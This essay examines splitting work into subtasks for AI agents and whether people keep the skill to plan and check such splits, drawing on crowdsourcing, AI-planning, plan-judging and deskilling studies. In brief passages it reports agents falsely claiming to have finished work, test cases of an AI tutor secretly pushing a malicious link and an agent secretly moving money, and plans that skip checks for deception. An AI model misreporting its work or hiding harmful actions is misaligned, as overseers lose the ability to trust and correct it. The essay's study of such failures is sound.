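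Suppose a feature would take a programmer a day to write. If you give the whole feature to an agent, you spend half an hour describing it and an hour reviewing the result. If you split it into 16 tasks, you spend ten minutes describing each and five minutes reviewing it, or four hours in total. Suppose also that you notice every failed attempt and start again with the same chance of success. If the agent gets the whole feature right with probability p, you spend an average of 1.5/p hours on it. If it gets each small task right 95% of the time, you spend an average of 4/0.95, or about 4.2 hours, on all 16.

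| Chance of getting the whole feature right | Your time if you hand it over whole | Your time with 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 36% | 4.2 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 80% | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The figures are invented, but they show how splitting a task into many small steps can go from helping to hurting as models improve. In Kumar and colleagues' study, developers did much better working in steps with an agent that usually failed on whole problems. The same comparison with a current model could well give a different result.

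The calculation also assumes that you can spot a failure in a day's worth of code within an hour. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and other mistakes are harder to see. Splitting the feature into three tasks, as in the library example, would take much less of your time than splitting it into 16, and would still give you two chances to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. With an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, doing all 16 checks for safety would take about 2.3 extra hours of your time per feature.

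## Letting the AI or the workers write the split

Many programmers already let the agent split a plan into pieces for review. If an AI could also split problems that the person doesn't understand, the person would only have to read the plan and approve it.

Researchers tried this with human workers first. In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012), Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann describe a system that took a request in ordinary words and had online crowd workers plan the job as well as do it. The procedure had four steps:

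1. **Price:** A worker decides whether the task is small enough to do for the payment on offer.
2. **Divide:** If it is too big, a worker breaks it into smaller tasks, and each of these goes back to the first step.
3. **Solve:** If it is small enough, a worker does it.
4. **Merge:** A worker combines the results of the smaller tasks into a result for the larger one, and so on up to the original request.

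Without supervision, the workers only partly succeeded. A request to plan a road trip grew to 55 subtasks, because the procedure includes a check that each task is small enough but no limit on the size of the whole plan. A request for a list of department chairs produced a list of chairs from IKEA. A worker told only to "list the chairs" could make this mistake, though nobody who had the whole request in mind would.

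Extra votes among the workers did not help. Voting removes independent mistakes, but a description that has lost its context probably misleads the voters in the same way it misled the worker, so five voters would only choose the best of several furniture lists.

Expert workers did better, and the results improved substantially when the requester monitored the plan as it developed, rewrote bad subtasks and asked for new solutions. A requester only had to know what the request meant to reject the IKEA list, but a missing technical step would have been harder to notice.

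### When an AI wrote the subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the small model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and estimated its confidence in each answer. Participants had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the model's answers to the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers chose questions on which the model had low confidence. The table shows the number of correct answers to the 122 test questions, using the majority answer where participants disagreed.

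| Kind of question | People without help | People with the AI's split |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that take several searches | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Understanding a long story | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Extremely hard specialist questions | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Logic, language and other puzzles | 13 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

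Altogether, people got 43 questions right on their own and 36 with the AI's splits. The counts for each kind of question are very small, so only the largest differences are informative.

The splits suited questions that people can answer by looking up one fact after another, such as which politician joined a council in the year of some other event. On these questions, people with the AI's split also beat the AI alone, which got six of the 20 right. The gain on the long stories is less impressive because the AI answered almost all of those subtasks itself and scored the same ten out of 16 without any people.

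On the science questions, the solver often had to satisfy several constraints at once, for example by working out a molecule's structure from measurements and its symmetry. The only question that people got right with a split was about a chemical synthesis that already went step by step. For some of the others, the AI was at least 90% confident in every subtask, asked people for nothing and still reached the wrong answer. (The correct option was always listed first, which may have flattered the people who worked without help.)

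In some logic puzzles, the split left out the hard step. Suppose Ann says that Ben is lying, Ben says that Cara is lying, and Cara says that Ann and Ben are both lying. The AI's subtasks for puzzles like this translated each statement into formal logic, which is easy. They did not include finding out which combination of liars and truth-tellers is consistent, which is the whole puzzle. (Only Ben is telling the truth.)

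The deception cases failed for a similar reason. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Its confidence also didn't indicate when it needed help, because in the deception cases it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

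The study doesn't describe any way for participants to add a subtask, so it did not test having a person approve the plan. That person could have compared the ten gardening tasks with the original question and seen that the tasks did not answer it. The researchers also suggest telling the AI what kind of task it is splitting and requiring it to include the step that determines the answer. That should help with deception, where people know what that step is. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, people may not know which step to require.

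GPT-5-mini is also weak by the standards of late 2026, and the participants were not specialists. Stronger models would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

### Harder tests of AI planning

Some newer benchmarks are too easy to show whether AI can split hard problems. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split calculations of the form (7 + 5) × (9 − 3), in which the brackets already mark where to split. The model always found the right three steps, but it also always got the right answer without splitting. In another of their tests, the model had to decide whether to divide a task, use a tool, write code or just think. It chose correctly in all 26 cases, so the test cannot distinguish it from a better planner.

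*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems from AI research. A model had to design experiments, learn from the results and design better ones, and the researchers compared it with the best human expert on each problem. A model that matched the expert's score with half the computing time for experiments counted as twice as good. By this measure, the best models have doubled in performance about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

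This is very fast progress, but the models were given a fixed problem and a score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) left more of the planning to models. It gave six of them the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas in 2026. The models' proposals fell well short of the papers. The models were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning a direction into a concrete approach, and the latter is much closer to writing a split.

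However, this test rewards models for resembling human researchers. A brilliant plan that no human group had thought of would count against the model. The OpenAI model that used algebraic number theory to refute Erdős's limit might have done badly on a test like this.

### Using each generation to plan for the next

Iterated amplification is one way to improve a weak planner. A person works out answers with an AI helper, and the next model learns to give those answers directly. One of the questions can be how to split a problem. The person might ask the helper for three splits, ask other copies of it what each one leaves out, and write a fourth that fixes the faults. The next model learns to propose something like the fourth split right away, and the person then tries to improve on that.

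The 2018 experiments by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested only part of this idea. In one of their problems, each number from 1 to 64 points to another number, and the task is to find where you end up after a given number of jumps. To follow 64 jumps, you can ask where 32 jumps lead and then where another 32 lead from there. If a model can follow one jump, a person using it can follow two, and the next model learns to do the same. After six rounds of doubling, the model can follow 64. The answers improve with each generation, but the rule for splitting stays the same, and the researchers knew it from the start.

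The splits can improve only if someone can recognise a better one. Lean can at least check that the lemmas in a formal proof together imply the theorem, but for most other problems a person has to judge the split, perhaps with an AI's advice. If that person prefers splits that look thorough but leave out an important question, the next model will learn to leave it out too. The workers in HCH face the same difficulty and have much less time to notice what is missing.

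### Whether judging a split is easier than writing one

The manager with the fading batteries would probably have approved an AI's plan that gave each department one subtask, since that was the manager's own plan. If the AI had also offered to sort the faded packs by date of manufacture and software version, the manager might have seen that this was quick and could reveal something the first plan would miss. Recognising that the sorting is useful takes less knowledge than thinking of it, but a manager who sees only the first plan has nothing to compare it with.

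*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI judge research plans. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterward, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement reached 68% only for comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time.

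Low agreement doesn't mean that each researcher is guessing. Suppose one proposal really is better, and each of two researchers independently recognises it with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of agreement is

q² + (1 − q)²

They agree 68% of the time if q is 80%, but only 53% of the time if q is 62%. The researchers may therefore have been better judges than the raw figures suggest. But if they share a mistaken belief, they will agree more often without being right.

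This accuracy matters a great deal for amplification. Suppose that in each generation the person chooses between two new splits, one a step better than the last generation's and one a step worse. Someone who chooses correctly 80% of the time gains an average of six steps in ten generations. At 62% the gain is 2.4 steps, and with a coin toss it is zero. (This too assumes that the mistakes are random. If the person always makes the same kind of mistake, it will accumulate.)

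AI judges did worse than the researchers on the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

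Fable 5 reached 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Models did worse when both answered the same question, partly because they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal addressed it. This is a drawback for someone who wants an AI to help choose a plan, because the plans will usually address the same problem. Removing the question from the instructions raised the models' scores by 17 points, though only 18 pairs answered the same question.

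The test is fairly close to approving an AI's plan, since an AI wrote the proposals and the judges knew the field. But nobody carried out the research, so a judge who disagreed with the majority might have been right. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) deals with this by having judges choose between two next steps in a task whose later results the researchers already know. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the human judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models did little thinking and could not search the web. A person deciding how to spend the next year can take much longer and ask the AI about every step. The results show that quick judgements of research plans are unreliable even among people in the field, but not how much better a patient judge would do.

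### Approving an AI's plan

When an AI writes the plan, it does some of the planning that short tasks were meant to leave to people. It must be given the overall goal, and it has to account for what each step will make possible later.

Some of the protection remains. The person can read the plan before anyone acts on it. If it includes copying a customer database to an outside server, the person can ask why and refuse. The workers still have limited tasks, and the person can check their results and stop the project between steps.

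Omissions from a plan are harder to notice. In another of the deception cases, an AI agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the case into 14 subtasks, on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none was to check whether the agent was acting suspiciously. A person looking for dangerous subtasks would have found none and missed this omission.

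How much the person has to know to spot a gap in a plan depends on what is missing. Anyone could see that advice about weeds does not settle whether a tutor is deceptive. Someone who had tried a few logic puzzles would notice that translating the statements does not solve them. It might take a chemist to see what a plan for a chemistry question lacks, and a battery engineer to ask about the charging schedule.

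People may also approve plans too easily. In another part of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, before they gave their own. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The participants were not experts and were judging answers rather than plans, but their approval was weak evidence that the AI was right.

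An approver can judge a plan better with some information that did not come from the planner. Another experiment in *OrchestraBench* planted errors early in a chain of calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 67% of the hard-to-detect errors when it also received a correct earlier value, but from only 8% without one. Similarly, the approver could list what they expect a plan to cover before reading it, or have a second AI write a plan without seeing the first. Differences between the two plans would show where to ask questions. If the same model writes both, though, they may leave out the same thing.

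If developers train the planner by rewarding it for projects' final scores, it may learn to include steps that raise the score for reasons nobody understands. The step-by-step training of Farquhar and colleagues guards against this. A person who approves plans can get a little of the same protection by rejecting any subtask whose purpose they don't understand, but that would also exclude some of the AI's best ideas. In a plan for the unit distance problem, the approver might well have rejected the subtask on algebraic number theory, unless the AI could explain what it had to do with points in a plane.

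## Whether people who stop doing the pieces can still split the whole

Judging a plan requires noticing what it leaves out, a skill people often learn by doing the work themselves. Anyone who has tiled a bathroom floor knows that the tiles raise it by a centimetre or two, so the door may no longer open. They also know that nobody should walk on the floor until the next day, and that old floors are rarely level. Someone who has never done the job might give the floor and the door to different workers and book the plumber for the afternoon the tiles are laid.

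A planner could learn all this from a book or an AI, but would have to think to ask about the door while planning the floor. If AI workers do all the pieces, people who used to do the work may slowly forget what they know, and people who start later may never learn it.

### What programmers know about their programs

The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, thought that programmers could never write all of this knowledge down. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory, and that the documentation is secondary. A programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real world, justify the way it works, and see how best to change it. Changing a program is much like splitting a job, because both require knowing which parts the work will affect.

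In Naur's main example, one group of programmers had written a compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated program, written discussions of its design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, they still planned to add patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the documentation described at length the facilities they should have used. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without this advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

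The first group corrected other people's plans for the new compiler, much as a person might correct an AI's plan, but did not write the compiler themselves. They could correct the plans because they had built the original.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He thought that rebuilding the theory from the documents alone was "strictly impossible", and that newcomers had to work alongside people who already had it. This seems too strong a conclusion from a few cases Naur knew personally or heard about from people involved. An AI that had read the documentation might well have told the second group about the facilities they overlooked, but it could not have told them about unwritten design ideas unless it could work them out from the program.

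### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in factories and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. That person gets less practice but needs more skill than before, because the situations left to them are the unusual ones.

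Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by using what they know and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they barely understand and soon forget. The first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Similarly, a company's experienced staff might plan AI work very well, and the company might discover only when they retire that their replacements can't.

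Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so the training should also teach general problem-solving. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

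People who plan work for AI are in a better position than Bainbridge's operators in some ways. They usually have days to respond instead of seconds, and they can ask the AI to explain what happened. They also get practice at planning, since they can learn from every failed split. Bainbridge's argument therefore gives good reason to expect them to get worse at doing the subtasks, but less reason to expect them to get worse at splitting the work. They lose this practice if they leave the splitting to the AI as well, as many programmers now do.

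### Learning a library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with a new kind of task. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Half, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot that could write both programs correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

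The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

The results also depended on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

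| What participants did with the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
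| Had it write the code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who had the AI write code could still learn a lot if they asked questions about it. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so curious people may have both asked more questions and remembered more of the answers.

The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it over, but doubts that they necessarily learn less overall. If you learn 75% as much from each task but do twice as many, you learn 1.5 times as much in total. You would break even by doing a third more tasks. Goedecke does not know whether this happens in practice. The calculation also works only if each new task teaches you something different, and someone who never has to fix an error may keep missing the same lesson.

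Goedecke also points out that about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that the rest were 25% faster than the group without AI. The chatbot used GPT-4o, which was already old, and a better model would probably have saved more time. But Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning even further, because people using them spend less time working out what to ask.

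Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so the loss does not seem limited to beginners. The quiz came right after the task and covered reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts. It did not test whether participants could design a program or divide up the work of writing one.

### Endoscopists in Poland, Norway and Japan

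Experienced doctors may also get worse at a skill after they start using AI to help with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and turned it on or off depending on the date. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

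Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial's percentages are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

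| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either Norwegian group. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade after the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive without AI rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like. But the less experienced Norwegian doctors had many months to improve, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

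The Polish result may have had little to do with skill. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. AI may have harmed their skills more than it helped them find adenomas, but something else may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients may have differed in other ways and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

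*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over three years in how well doctors at a Japanese centre performed colonoscopies without AI. A published comment on the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raised the concern that AI might have drawn doctors' attention to small, harmless growths, because they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. This explanation is uncertain because the study did not assign patients at random. People who plan from AI reports could similarly come to think only about what the reports mention.

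*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. That study is weak evidence of a general decline and even weaker evidence about planning, because spotting a growth on a screen is a single subtask.

### What Anthropic's engineers said

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 about how they used its model Claude. Most said they kept high-level design for themselves. They gave Claude work they could easily check, and one would let it try any part of a project that was "sufficiently decoupled from the rest".

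You can't tell whether a part is sufficiently decoupled without knowing how the rest works, and these engineers had mostly learned that by writing code. One said some tasks were quicker to do than to explain to Claude, because they knew so much about their team's code that Claude didn't. It took experience to see the danger in another case, where a security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a very talented junior colleague might.

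Some engineers worried about losing the skills they needed to write and criticise code. One said that when producing something is so easy, it gets harder to take the time to learn. Another noticed that junior colleagues asked fewer questions because they now went to Claude first. If Naur was right that newcomers learn a program's theory from the people who have it, the drop in questions could matter more than any individual's loss of practice.

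Others thought they were learning more. Engineers who had specialised in servers or databases were now building web pages too, and could try an idea with colleagues in a few hours instead of a couple of weeks. Someone who works on every part of a system may learn more about how the parts interact than a specialist who writes one part by hand.

The survey can't settle who is right, because it relies on what people noticed about themselves. An engineer who has lost the ability to recognise a bad design will not report having missed one. The staff also worked for the company that makes Claude, and the models have improved greatly since. Even then, the division of work between staff and AI was changing. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the company's use of its coding agent in six months, though more than half of the staff said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their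 work.

Many of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey already work without an agent some of the time, which is close to what Bainbridge advised. Goedecke suggests that engineers may one day have to spend 20% of their time studying their code. An employer that pays only for finished features has little reason to allow this, at least until engineers' lack of knowledge about the code causes an expensive mistake.

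### Companies that moved production away

Companies can also lose knowledge when they stop doing the work. In *Restoring American Competitiveness* (2009), Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School argued that American firms that moved production abroad often lost the ability to design new products. Computer makers first paid Asian suppliers to assemble circuit boards, then to assemble whole computers, and eventually to design them. By 2009, Pisano and Shih wrote, nearly every American brand of notebook computer except Apple was designed in Asia.

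This could happen because engineers learn from factories which designs are hard to make. If a thinner case keeps cracking on the production line, the supplier's engineers find out that day and can use what they learn in the next design. The American engineers may hear only that the price has gone up.

But Apple had also moved its production to Asia, and it remained very good at design. Nvidia has designed chips since 1993 without ever owning a factory to make them. A computer maker may also hand over design because it has decided that design no longer earns enough money, in which case the loss of skill results from the decision rather than causing it. Erica Fuchs and Randolph Kirchain (2010) found that moving production of optical communication components to East Asia made an older design cheaper than a newer, more integrated one, so firms had a reason to stop developing the newer design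 even if they still knew how.

Pisano and Shih accepted part of this objection. In a 2012 article, they argued that companies can safely separate design from production when designers can specify the product without knowing much about how the factory works. They thought separation was risky when small changes in production change the product itself, as with some biological drugs. Chip designers can work far from the factory because the manufacturer gives them detailed rules about what it can make. Aircraft engine makers had no such complete set of rules for their control systems, and they kept engineers who understood the parts they bought.

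This suggests that people can most safely hand subtasks to AI when the interfaces between those subtasks are stable and written down. On a new kind of problem, people may have to do some of the subtasks themselves to find out what the interfaces are.

### Architects, conductors and coaches

Many people successfully direct work they don't do themselves. An architect can design a good house without ever laying a brick, and a conductor cannot play most of the instruments in the orchestra. The head of a research laboratory may not have done an experiment in 20 years.

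Most of them did some of the work earlier, though. Laboratory heads usually spent years doing experiments as students and junior researchers. Conductors have usually learned at least one instrument, and Arturo Toscanini began his career as a cellist. The standard American training programme for architects requires 3,740 hours of practical experience. These include 1,520 hours on developing and documenting projects and 360 hours on the construction phase, when trainees see what happens to a design on site. This teaches them what bricklayers need to know from a drawing, without requiring them to lay bricks.

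Amanda Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald (2011) found statistical evidence that teams in the American professional basketball league tended to win more under coaches who had been outstanding players. Better knowledge of the game may not fully explain this, since players may also listen more to a former star. Some coaches have succeeded without that background. Erik Spoelstra never played in the league, but won championships as head coach of the Miami Heat in 2012 and 2013. He had joined the team in 1995 as its video coordinator, which involved watching many games closely.

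People may be able to split a problem without having done every piece themselves, or even the most important one, but they seem to need long, close contact with the work and with what goes wrong in it. An AI can make this easier, for example by showing a planner how each failed subtask went wrong. It can also let someone plan and finish many more projects in a year than they could with human workers, and learn from each one. This would be a new way to learn to split problems, but only for people who look at more than the final results.

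### How to test it

None of these studies measured whether people who stop doing the pieces get worse at splitting problems, and no published experiment appears to have done so. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate work, but that their later ability to work without it is unchanged or worse, depending on how they used it. The paper adds that current data on AI use show much more about how people apply skills they already have than about whether they are acquiring new ones.

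A cheap first test could adapt Correa and colleagues' experiment on small networks, in which participants chose subgoals after practising the journeys themselves. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups:

- **Doing:** They make the journeys themselves.
- **Watching:** They choose each destination and watch an AI make every move.
- **Results only:** They choose each destination and learn only how many moves the AI needed.

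Everyone would then choose subgoals for new journeys in the same network. If those who watched did as well as those who travelled, planners could keep their knowledge by following the AI's work closely. If those who watched did much worse, planners would probably have to keep doing some of the work themselves.

A more realistic version could follow new programmers for a year. Some would write code by hand, some would only direct agents, and some would direct agents but write one piece by hand every week. All three groups would take the same test before and after the year. Each participant would have a day, without AI help, to split a large change to an unfamiliar program into subtasks. Identical AI workers, told to stay within their subtasks, would then carry out every split several times, and hidden tests would show whether the finished program worked. The change should include at least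 one trap like the fading batteries, where two parts cause a fault only together. Participants would also review a finished plan from which the researchers had removed an essential subtask.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 60% of the splits by people who write code lead to a working program, compared with 45% of the splits by people who only direct agents. With one split per person, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shen and Tamkin had 26 in each group. Researchers would need fewer people if each person split several programs. Even so, a year-long study would be too short to show what experienced programmers forget over a decade.
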